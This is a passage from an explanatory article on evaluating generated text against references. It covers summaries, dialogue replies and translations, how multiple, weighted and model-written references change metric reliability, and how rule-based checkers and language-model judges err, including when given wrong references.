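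The results for GUMSum and DUC2004 are less informative because they cover only four systems, all of them language models. Four systems form six pairs, so reversing a single pair lowers tau by 0.33. On GUMSum, the tau between pairs of rankings ranged from −1 to 1 for most metrics, so some pairs of draws ranked the systems in opposite orders. The researchers say the high values on DUC2004 may be a side effect of its very short summaries.

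BERTScore's advantage over n-gram metrics also depends on which systems are ranked. When only the four language models were compared on SummEval, BERTScore's tau fell to 0.62, close to the 0.59 of both BLEU and ROUGE-L, while BLEURT's was 0.80. Part of the stability in the first column therefore comes from older systems, which are easier to tell apart because they differ more in quality.

Rankings generally became more stable with more references, but how quickly depended on how the references were combined. When ROUGE took the best match among the references, it needed five to ten on SummEval to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. When it averaged over the references, ROUGE-L overtook BERTScore with more than three.

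#### Stable rankings can still be wrong

A trustworthy ranking must be stable, but stability does not make it correct. For example, a metric that ranked systems by summary length would give the same ranking with any set of references. With a single reference, BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval, but its scores for individual summaries agreed less well with human ratings than ROUGE's did. It overtook the n-gram metrics only when more references were available.

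On SummEval, where the rated outputs came from systems built before current language models, correlations with human ratings of individual summaries were weak but improved steadily as the researchers added references. On GUMSum, where all the outputs came from language models, the correlations were even weaker, and adding references had no effect or made them slightly worse. Extra references therefore helped most with older systems, which researchers now have the least reason to test.

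The GUMSum ratings came from three master's students in computational linguistics. They rated the models' summaries and the human references without knowing which were which, using a scale of 1 to 5:

| Writer | Coherence | Consistency with source | Fluency | Relevance | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
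| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 3B | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| People (average) | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

*References Matter* concludes that the models' summaries typically scored higher than the human ones. This is clearest for Claude, whose summaries equalled or beat the human average on every criterion. Raters chose each model's summary as the best more often than a typical human summary, but they also chose the summaries of three of the four models as the worst more often. On this evidence, the models wrote about as well as the people did, and one of them wrote somewhat better.

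This undermines the reasoning behind the metrics. A large distance from the reference is at least some evidence of a fault when the reference is the best available summary, but it is little help in judging which of the two is better when the output is as good as the reference. The small differences between the models also help explain the weak correlations, since no metric can correlate strongly with ratings that are nearly all between 4 and 5 and differ partly by chance.

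### Longer answers to questions

A study of search answers largely rules out poor references as an explanation for weak results like these. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) examined retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and writes an answer based on them. For each of 65 topics, the study had six answers of about 250 words. People wrote a bulleted list, an essay and a news article, and GPT-4o also wrote one of each.

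Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and a statistical model turned their choices into a ranking for each topic. The researchers then used the top-ranked answer as the reference and ranked the other five by their similarity to it, once each with BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. If closeness to an excellent answer indicates quality, these rankings should resemble the human ones.

The metrics' rankings agreed only weakly with the human rankings. Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two lists, was 0.29 for BERTScore, 0.27 for BLEU and 0.26 for ROUGE-L when the human ranking was for overall quality. Across the seven qualities that the workers judged, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.34. The metrics did somewhat better at placing the best of the five answers above the worst. The highest correlation on this task was 0.477, for BLEU on logical coherence, which means that BLEU ordered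 the two answers correctly in 48 of the 65 topics, compared with about 32 expected from guessing.

Disagreement among the workers accounts for some of the shortfall. Their agreement averaged 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, and rose to 0.41 after the researchers removed the least reliable workers' judgements. However, the design probably helped the metrics. The workers generally preferred GPT-4o's answers, so GPT-4o must often have written the reference, and its other answers to the same question probably both resembled the reference and ranked high.

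*Lexara-RF* (2026) found similar problems when it evaluated programs that answer questions about data in conversation and with charts. The correlations with human judgement were 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore. Metrics designed for this task did substantially better whether or not they used a reference, so much of the problem here was the crude comparison of texts.

*RECOM* (2026) studied language models' answers to open-ended Reddit questions. Even with several references per question, different families of metrics ranked the models differently. N-gram metrics distinguished genuine answers from unrelated text but gave the models very similar scores. BERTScore separated the models more clearly, though largely because their answers differed in length. It also had a floor of about 84%, so a score of 85% did not mean that an answer was 85% similar to the reference. The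 same caution applies to the peer-review systems' BERTScores, which all lie between 83.6 and 84.2.

### Earlier comparisons

Researchers had seen large differences between tasks before current language models existed. In *BEAMetrics*, Scialom and Hill (2021) collected human ratings of correctness from 11 datasets and computed how well common metrics agreed with them. With one reference, BLEURT's correlation with the ratings was 0.77 for descriptions of data tables and just over 0.5 for image captions. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.46 for summaries, 0.23 for open-ended question answering and 0.15 for questions about images that require outside knowledge.

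Scialom and Hill attribute the decline to the harder tasks' more complicated range of valid answers and greater need for general knowledge. Newer metrics did not always perform better on these tasks. In open-ended question answering, ROUGE-1 reached 0.36 and BERTScore only 0.12.

Translation does not fit the pattern neatly. BLEURT's correlation for translation was 0.23, the same as for question answering, although valid translations vary much less than captions do. Each dataset covers different systems and uses its own rating method, and correlations tend to be lower when the outputs are close in quality, so the effect of having many valid answers cannot be isolated from these figures. Comparing the same outputs with different numbers of references isolates it better. On the two captioning datasets, BLEU's correlation was about 0.3 with one reference and about 0.5 with all of them.

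In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, 25 volunteers rated 100 replies to Twitter messages and 100 replies in chat-room conversations about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain these low correlations, because the ratings from two randomly chosen groups of raters had a correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets.

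BLEU-1 also showed a length bias on the Twitter replies. Replies whose length differed from the reference's by more than about six words scored 0.10 on average, compared with 0.17 for replies closer in length. The volunteers rated the two groups almost equally, at 2.57 and 2.66 out of 5.

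## How far do more references help?

Adding references gives a correct output more chances to match one. Suppose that a share $p$ of people would reply to a message with a certain meaning, and that the test's builders collect replies from $k$ people independently. The probability that none of the $k$ references has that meaning is

$$(1-p)^k$$

A meaning that 10% of people would express is missing from a single reference 90% of the time, from all of five references 59% of the time, and from all of ten references 35% of the time. Reducing the chance that it is missing to below 5% takes 29 references, or 299 if only 1% of people would express it.

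The same arithmetic shows what happens to the bias towards common answers. In the earlier model, people's replies had four valid meanings with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If an output scores 1 whenever it matches at least one reference, the expected scores of three systems that never make a mistake are:

| References | Always the most common meaning | Answers as people do | Always the least common meaning |
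|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Adding references eventually removes the bias, but slowly, and adding only a few can widen the absolute gap. With three references, the first two systems score 0.784 and 0.635, a gap of 0.149, compared with 0.10 for a single reference.

These figures depend on scoring each output by its best match among the references. If the evaluator instead averages an output's scores over all the references, the expected scores stay at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 however many references there are, because each reference is a random draw from the same population. Averaging makes the score less dependent on which replies the builders collected, but it does not change the bias.

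### Finding extra replies in other conversations

Searching for exact repeats of a conversation would yield few extra replies, as Galley and colleagues point out, since the more context a conversation includes, the less likely it is to recur. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, looked for similar conversations instead. They had 29 million exchanges from Twitter, each made up of an earlier post, a message and a reply. For a test item with message $m$ and reply $r$, they gave every other exchange, with message $\tilde m$ and reply $\tilde r$, the score

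$$s = d(\tilde m, m)\,\big(\alpha\, d(\tilde r, r) + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon\big)$$

Here $d$ is BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the similarity of the replies matters, and $\epsilon$ prevents a score of zero when a reply shares no words with the original.

The search returned the 15 best candidate replies for each of 2,114 test items that raters had already selected for quality. People then rated each candidate as a reply to the test item's own context and message. The researchers kept only candidates that scored at least 4 out of 5, which excluded most of them. The finished test set had an average of 3.58 references per message, with a range of 1 to 10.

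To check whether BLEU was informative with these references, the researchers held out one reference from each set and scored it against the rest. These human replies scored 6.08 out of 100. A system that treated replying as translation scored 3.21, and replies picked at random scored 0.33. The three scores are in the right order, but even a good human reply shared very little wording with the other good replies.

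The search formula favours replies that resemble the original one, so the new references are not independent draws and probably cover fewer meanings than the arithmetic above suggests. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, object to mined references for this reason, saying they do not show how much replies to a message naturally vary.

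### Giving references positive and negative weights

Sordoni and colleagues discarded the candidates that people rated poorly. In a follow-up study, Galley and colleagues kept them and gave each candidate a weight $w_j$ between −1 and +1, rescaled from five people's ratings. In one exchange from their data, one person wrote that thunder sounds scarier outdoors, and the other answered "play in the rain". The mined reply "i'm scared of the thunder" received a weight of 0.5, while "Ohh i love that song", which came from an exchange about music, received −0.2.

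Their metric, Discriminative BLEU or ΔBLEU, keeps BLEU's brevity penalty and geometric mean but replaces the precisions. For one output $y$ with references $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the new precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \max_{j:\, g \in r_j} \big\{ w_j \cdot \min\big(\text{count}_y(g),\ \text{count}_{r_j}(g)\big) \big\}}{\sum_{g} \max_{j} \big\{ w_j \cdot \text{count}_y(g) \big\}}$$

As before, $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams of the output. Each matching n-gram gets the weight of the highest-weighted reference that contains it, so an n-gram that occurs only in bad references lowers the score. The denominator is the total the output would get if all its n-grams occurred in the highest-weighted reference. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary BLEU. For a whole test set, the numerator and denominator are summed over all items before dividing. This matters because a single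 bad reply can have a negative precision, which has no logarithm.

Suppose the invitation to go for a run has three references: "i would love to go" with weight 1, "sure give me a minute" with weight 0.9 and "i would hate to run" with weight −0.8. Consider the reply "i would hate to go", which is invalid because the person has been looking forward to a run all week. Under plain BLEU-2, all five words and all four two-word runs occur in some reference, so it gets a perfect score of 1.0. In the weighted version, "i", "would", "to" and "go" each earn 1 because the first reference contains them, while "hate" earns −0.8. Among the two-word runs, "i would" and "to go" earn 1, and "would hate" and "hate to" earn −0.8:

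$$p_1 = \frac{4 - 0.8}{5} = 0.64, \qquad p_2 = \frac{2 - 1.6}{4} = 0.10, \qquad \sqrt{0.64 \times 0.10} \approx 0.25$$

In "sure give me ten minutes", three words and two pairs of adjacent words match the second reference, and each match counts as 0.9. The precisions are 2.7/5 for single words and 1.8/4 for pairs, which give a score of 0.49.

| Draft reply | Valid? | BLEU-2 | Weighted BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
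| sure give me ten minutes | yes | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| yes happy to go | yes | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| i would hate to go | no | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Only the weighted version ranks both valid replies above the invalid one. If the bad reference were simply deleted, plain BLEU-2 would again give the invalid reply 0.63, still higher than either valid reply.

Galley and colleagues tested the metric on seven systems that wrote replies to the Twitter messages. They compared the systems two at a time over batches of 100 replies and measured how well the difference in metric scores tracked the difference in human ratings. Spearman's correlations, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

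| References used | BLEU | Weighted BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One | .260 (.178 to .337) | .280 (.199 to .357) |
| Those with a weight of at least 0.6 | .343 (.265 to .416) | .405 (.331 to .474) |
| All | .318 (.239 to .392) | .484 (.415 to .546) |

Adding good references helped BLEU, but adding the rest made it slightly worse, because BLEU gives a poor reference the same weight as an excellent one. The weighted metric continued to improve, but its correlation of .484 is moderate and applies to averages over 100 replies, so the metric remains a weak guide to the quality of any single reply.

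The researchers report only a small gain from negatively rated references, although these matter a lot in the worked example, and note that most of the mined replies had positive ratings. Most of the improvement from .405 to .484 therefore came from mediocre replies with small positive weights. A negative reference can only penalise a mistake that uses its wording, and few mined replies happen to match the wording of a system's mistakes. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) describes a more deliberate source of negative references, the DailyDialog++ dataset. It has several valid replies to each of about 19,000 conversations, along with invalid replies that share words or themes with the conversation.

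Weighted references also require many ratings. Rating 15 candidates five times each for 2,114 messages takes more than 150,000 ratings, whereas the researchers collected about 126,000 to compare the systems directly. The method saves work only if many later systems are scored on the same test.

### Asking people to write more replies

Gupta and colleagues avoided mining by paying crowd workers to write replies. They cut each of 1,000 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues, after every turn except the last, which gave 6,740 contexts. For each context, a worker wrote four different replies, and these and the original served as references. In a check on 100 contexts, raters judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

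The researchers scored each output against only its closest reference. In one example, a diner asks for the check and a model generates the reply "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". Raters gave this reply the highest possible mark. Its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 against the original reference, in which the server asks how everything was. The score was 0.33 with the four new references, including one in which the server promises to be right back with the check.

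To see whether such cases were typical, five people rated replies from four models and one human writer in 100 contexts. These are some of the Spearman correlations with the ratings of individual replies:

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | .025 | .208 |
| BLEU-4 | .035 | .220 |
| METEOR | .106 | .225 |
| ROUGE-L | .072 | .220 |
| Vector Extrema | .192 | .279 |

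With more references, all 11 metrics in the study improved, and BLEU-2 went from practically useless to weak. But the highest correlation was only .279.

Adding references also changed how human replies ranked against the models' replies. With a single reference, BLEU-2 ranked the human replies fourth out of five, behind three neural models. With several references, it ranked them first, at 0.164, while the best model scored 0.106. The paper concludes that metrics using multiple references consistently rank people above models, but in its own results Vector Extrema and another metric based on word vectors still scored one of the models slightly higher. The human replies were also not fully independent of the references, because the worker who wrote the reply under test had usually written most of the references too, under instructions to make them all different.

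The correlation rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues infer that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. However, if 10% of people would express a particular meaning, eight independent references would still miss it 43% of the time. Because the correlations were so low, the levelling-off is at least as likely to reflect the limits of the metrics, which compare wording crudely and cannot separate good unmatched replies from bad ones.

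The researchers also doubt that every message needs the same number of references. "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer kinds of reply than "What did you do yesterday?", so a fixed total of references would be more useful if the second question had more of them.

Several references make it possible to measure a system's variety as well as its quality. The system writes several replies $y_1, y_2, \dots$ to one message, and the evaluator finds the closest reply to each of the $M$ references and averages the results:

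$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{i}\, m(y_i, r_j)$$

A system that repeats the most common answer scores badly because it leaves most of the references unmatched. With BLEU-2 as $m$, this measure correlated at .205 with people's ratings of how varied the appropriate replies were. A common alternative is the share of the outputs' two-word runs that are distinct. It ignores the references, so a system can score well by writing varied nonsense, and it correlated at −.128 with the same ratings.

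### Asking language models to write references

Language models can produce extra references much more cheaply. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-3.5 rewrite each human reference in ten ways, with a different instruction each time, such as to change the order, the voice or the level of formality. They then scored each output by its best match among the original reference and its ten variants.

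They tested the method on translations from WMT's 2022 comparison. The system columns below give pairwise accuracy over three language pairs, and the segment columns give Kendall's tau for individual Chinese-to-English translations. The last column uses the average over all the references instead of the best match.

| Metric | System, one reference | System, best of 11 | Segment, one reference | Segment, best of 11 | Segment, average of 11 |
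|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% | .145 | .194 | .166 |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% | .316 | .342 | .322 |
| BLEURT | 84.7% | 84.7% | .361 | .377 | .355 |
| COMET | 82.8% | 83.9% | .356 | .368 | .339 |

Extra references helped most with the metrics that are worst at recognising paraphrases. With 11 references, BLEU ranked systems about as well as BERTScore did with one, but still much less well than COMET did with one. Switching from BLEU to COMET therefore improved the rankings more than giving BLEU ten extra references. Further rewrites continued to help, but the learned metrics gained little beyond about 20.

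Most agreement scores also rose for summaries and image captions. A second GPT-3.5 model rated 94.6% of the rewrites as preserving the original meaning, and removing the rest barely changed the results.

Rewriting references suits translation much better than conversation because it adds only new wording. A valid refusal is as far from ten rewrites of an acceptance as it was from the original acceptance. The vectors for two rewrites of the same sentence were only 0.049 apart on average, where 0 means that they point the same way.

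*References Matter* also objects that text from language models varies less than human text and has patterns of its own, so using it in place of human references may introduce new biases. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for both parts of this concern. It is a benchmark for Khmer, the official language of Cambodia, with 50 open-ended school questions whose references all come from language models.

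They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. They measured how many of the three-character sequences in a separate set of answers also appeared in each model's references. With equal numbers of Japanese references, the share was 76% for the base version of Gemma 4 31B and 48% for the trained version. For a Qwen model, it was 71% and 60%. The separate answers came from base models, which may have exaggerated the difference, but the base version also scored higher, at 58% to 48%, in a smaller Khmer test that used answers from trained models.

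Generating references with models from several developers works better than simply using base models, which write more invalid answers. With 40 references per question, coverage rose from 59% when one model family wrote them all to 74% when eight families did.

References also favour the models that wrote them. Including a model's own answers among the references raised its score by up to 0.04 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and changed eight of the 19 positions in the ranking. In a set with four model families, when one family's references were replaced with another's, the model that wrote the originals scored about 0.03 to 0.05 lower, and other models from the same developer also scored lower. The benchmark therefore scores each model without its own references, but keeps those written by related models.

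### Best match or average?

Evaluators usually either take the best match or average over the references, and whether extra references help can depend on this choice. In Tang and colleagues' test, averaging over 11 references made BLEURT and COMET worse at judging single translations than they were with one reference. For English-to-German translation, averaging lowered tau by a mean of 2.8 points across six metrics, on a scale of 0 to 100, whereas taking the best match raised it by 1.9 points. A good translation should be close to one of the references but need not be close to all of them. Averaging can still make rankings more stable, as it did for ROUGE in *References Matter*.

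*Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks* (Vázquez and Torres, 2026) appears to show that more references lower the scores. Vázquez and Torres trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to turn structured instructions into sentences. An instruction might be to greet the user, or to recommend a certain pub and mention its prices. Every sentence paired with an instruction in the dataset serves as a reference for it, so some instructions have one reference and others have thousands.

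On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about bookings and travel, and EMPATHIC, a set of health-coaching sessions, scores clearly fell as the number of references rose. This happened with both BLEU and LaBSE, which compares sentence vectors. On E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, the number of references made little difference.

The method of scoring accounts for much of this. Vázquez and Torres compared each output with all its references and averaged the scores. They attribute the decline to the fact that an output is unlikely to score highly against every reference. One of their examples fits this explanation. The output "Hello!" had a LaBSE score of only 0.59, although "Hello." was among its 25 references and its best match must have scored close to 1. If it had scored 1 against that reference and 0.5 against each of the other 24, the average would have been 0.52.

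The study also compares different instructions rather than adding references to the same one. The instruction to say goodbye in MultiWOZ has 5,394 references, ranging from thanking the user for trying the system to wishing them a good day. An instruction to give a particular address and booking number may have only one, because it leaves little room for variation. Instructions with many references therefore tend to be the open-ended ones, where valid sentences vary more. E2E is consistent with this explanation, since its 46 references for one restaurant all give the same few facts in similar words. The results show that averaged scores penalise open-ended items, not that collecting more references makes a test worse.

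### Stability and validity with hundreds of references

Khmer PFGen-Bench has far more references than any of the conversation tests. Nine models from different families generated 29,321 answers, and automatic filters for format, duplicates, length and keywords kept 18,274 of them, or about 365 per question. A model's score is the average of three parts. Fluency measures how common the answer's character sequences are in the references. Truthfulness measures how much of the answer consists of short sequences that occur in at least 2% of the references. Despite its name, it does not check facts. Helpfulness checks for keywords that a correct answer should contain.

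Loem and colleagues then tested how many references the benchmark needs. They ranked 19 models using smaller sets drawn from the pool and compared each ranking with the one from the full pool of about 365 references per question. Sets of 40 references per question gave nearly the same ranking, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.95 to 1.00, even when a single family had written all 40.

Such stability is likely whether or not the scores are accurate. The keyword part makes up a third of the score and does not use the references. The 19 models' scores also range widely, from 0.28 to 0.875, so small changes can reorder only models with similar scores.

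A ranking can also be stable when the references are wrong. The filters do not check facts, and nobody verified the answers in the main pool one by one. In a separate run with one of the nine models, a native speaker checked 50 answers that had passed the filters and judged only 26 valid. If every sample of references contains similar mistakes, every sample can produce the same ranking, and a model that makes those mistakes will benefit each time.

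Comparing the scores with human judgement tests validity more directly. A native speaker ranked six models' answers to 40 questions without seeing the models' names or scores. Four of the models were leading ones, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, and two were small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The human ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by benchmark score on the same answers, differing only in the order of two neighbouring models. Its correlation with the published leaderboard was 0.83.

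The agreement on individual answers was much less even. When the speaker preferred one of two answers to the same question, the benchmark agreed in the following share of cases:

| Answers compared | Agreement with the native speaker |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 87.9% |
| A leading model and a small model | 97.4% |
| Two leading models | 59.8% |

The benchmark's scores almost always separate a strong model from a weak one, but they rank two strong answers correctly only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The small models scored about 0.35 on the leaderboard and the four leading ones between 0.78 and 0.88, so the high correlation across six models mostly reflects a difference that a reader of Khmer would notice at once.

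The human evidence is thin because the judgements came from one of the paper's authors, who also wrote the questions and the keyword rules, and no second rater checked them. Some of the disagreement between leading models may therefore reflect one person's taste. But even with hundreds of references per question, the results did not show that the benchmark can reliably rank good answers, which is what matters most when choosing among the best models.

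## Does a language-model judge solve the problem?

A language-model judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, so it avoids many of the falsely low scores that word matching produces. It may still reject a correct answer that differs in meaning from the reference, depending on what the evaluator asks it to decide.

### Three uses of a judge

In the narrowest use, an equivalence check, the judge decides whether the output means the same as the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of automatic checkers for mathematics, includes a prompt for judging whether an answer is "mathematically equivalent to the Ground Truth Answer". Evaluators can instead present the reference as one example of a good answer and ask whether the output is also good. They can also leave out the reference and give the judge only the input, the context and the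 output.

The uses differ in the earlier case where the reference accepts an invitation and the system writes a valid refusal.

| Use of the judge | Question it has to answer | Can it accept the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence check | Does this mean the same as the reference? | No |
| Reference as an example | Is this also a good answer? | Yes |
| No reference | Is this a good answer to the message? | Yes |

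A perfect equivalence check would do no better than a perfect similarity metric. In the earlier model with four valid meanings, it would still favour the system that always picks the most common meaning, whereas a perfect judge of either of the other two kinds would give full marks to every system that makes no mistakes. Real judges are imperfect, and may still reward resemblance to the reference even when told that it is only an example.

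Many benchmarks avoid the issue by using questions with one answer. An equivalence check works for these questions, but a judge's accuracy on them is no evidence of how it would treat a valid refusal.

### Correct answers that automatic checkers reject

Even when a question has only one answer, there can be many ways to write it. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a rule-based checker misses correct answers for this reason. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker that can recognise some equivalent formulas, rejected about 226,000 responses that were in the required format.

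Two other language models then rechecked these rejections, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and judged all but one correct. They did not check the responses that the two models turned down, so the true share could be higher.

This figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so 87,000 is less than 9% of the total. That is still a large error for a task with definite answers. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality. *Hybrid Reinforcement*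 (2025) gives an extreme case, in which a checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put the formula in a box, as models often do with final answers.

Rule-based checkers make more mistakes on less structured answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers on a broader set of questions from the web.

Replacing the rules with a judge model can introduce new errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers, most of them about training models on the checkers' verdicts. In one study it cites, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

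Some of these false acceptances occur when a response contains no answer, only a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". According to the survey, Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 80.6% of such responses, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. However, one model built to score mathematics erred mostly in the other direction, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

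Xu and colleagues combine the two methods. Their small judge checks only the answers that the rules have rejected, so it can reverse a wrong rejection but cannot overturn a correct acceptance. It can still accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and Gupta and Joshi note that the paper does not report how often this happens.

### Word matching against trained graders

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared word matching with judge models on the outputs of 36 language models across 15 tasks. Four of the tasks ask questions about a passage given to the model. For these, the conventional method extracts the text after "Final answer:" and scores it against the reference with ROUGE-L. As an alternative, the researchers trained a small language model (210 million parameters) on about a million examples to label an answer correct or incorrect, given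 the question and the reference.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts each method got right. Qwen 3 0.6B is another small model, tested with and without training on the same examples. Gemma 3 12B is a larger general-purpose model that was given only a prompt.

| Task | ROUGE-L | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen 3 0.6B, untrained | Qwen 3 0.6B, trained | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.6 | 90.8 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
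| SQuAD-v2 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 |
| CoQA | 67.0 | 88.2 | 75.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | 77.0 | 88.2 | 69.3 | 90.5 | 92.5 |

Both trained graders beat word matching by at least 11 points on every task. Using a language model was not enough on its own, since the untrained Qwen model did worse than ROUGE-L on three of the four tasks. BERT-as-a-Judge came first only on HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2, the two tasks with examples in its training data, and Gemma did better on the other two.

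The labels treated as correct came from another language model, Nemotron. Eleven people checked a sample of them and agreed with 97.5%, so the labels are good. But the trained graders also learned from Nemotron's labels, which gives them some advantage over the models that didn't.

The learned metric BLEURT judged only 23.5% of CoQA answers correctly, probably more because of the cut-off than the metric. The researchers counted any BLEURT score above 0.5 as an acceptance. With that cut-off, BLEURT was right 15.1% of the time on an easy multiple-choice test and 80.0% of the time on a hard mathematics competition, as we would expect if it rejected almost every answer. If it did the same on CoQA, about 76% of the answers there were correct, and accepting every answer would have beaten ROUGE-L's 67.0%.

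Rigid matching also distorted comparisons between models. On the passage tasks, it understated the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B by 28.7 points, although almost all of that model's answers followed the required format. Long-winded answers were a common cause of the understatement. On multiple-choice questions, rigid matching lowered Qwen 3 32B by about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models.

### When the judge and the reference disagree

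An equivalence check needs a judge that grades against the reference even when the reference contradicts what the judge model learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time.

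In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swap replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that suited the question, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland consists of. The researchers kept this answer only if none of the judges, when asked, called it the correct one.

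GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference. Every question therefore had two references and two answers, which make four pairings:

| Reference | Answer | Verdict that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, calculated separately for the original references ($a=o$) and the swapped ones ($a=s$):

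$$\text{ACC}^a = \frac{R_{a,o} + R_{a,s}}{2N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $R_{a,o}$ is the number of correct verdicts on answers that match the original references, and $R_{a,s}$ is the number of correct verdicts on answers that match the swapped references. A judge that always follows the reference scores 100% in both conditions. A judge that ignores the reference and always grades by the true answer scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones. A judge that rejects everything scores 50%.

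Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The results below cover six of them on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted an answer when the reference was wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the wrong answer that matched | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
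| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B (thinking) | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |

Judges with similar accuracy behaved differently. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the answers that matched the wrong reference and about 86% of the true answers, so its 49.8% accuracy is close to what it would get by rejecting every answer. The small Qwen 3 model accepted most answers of both kinds.

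GPT-4o's accuracy fell less in other conditions. Plausible swaps lowered it from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ. Random swaps lowered it from 98.0% to 70.9% on PopQA, where most questions are "who" questions and another person's name still makes sense as an answer.

Several results suggest a conflict between the reference and what the judge learned in training. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was the judge's own mistaken answer. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model's knowledge is less settled. For GPT-4o on SciQ, explicitly telling the model to rely only on the reference reduced the drop for random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before its verdict increased the drop to 66.2 points, and the model appealed to the true answer in its written reasoning.

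The paper concludes that the problem persists with more capable judges. The results support this for model size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The conclusion is much less convincing for GPT-5, the newest judge in the study (from August 2025), which lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The ordinary version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model also lost 49.3 points on SciQ, while the version trained to reason at length lost only 13.8.

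#### Is it a fault to ignore a wrong reference?

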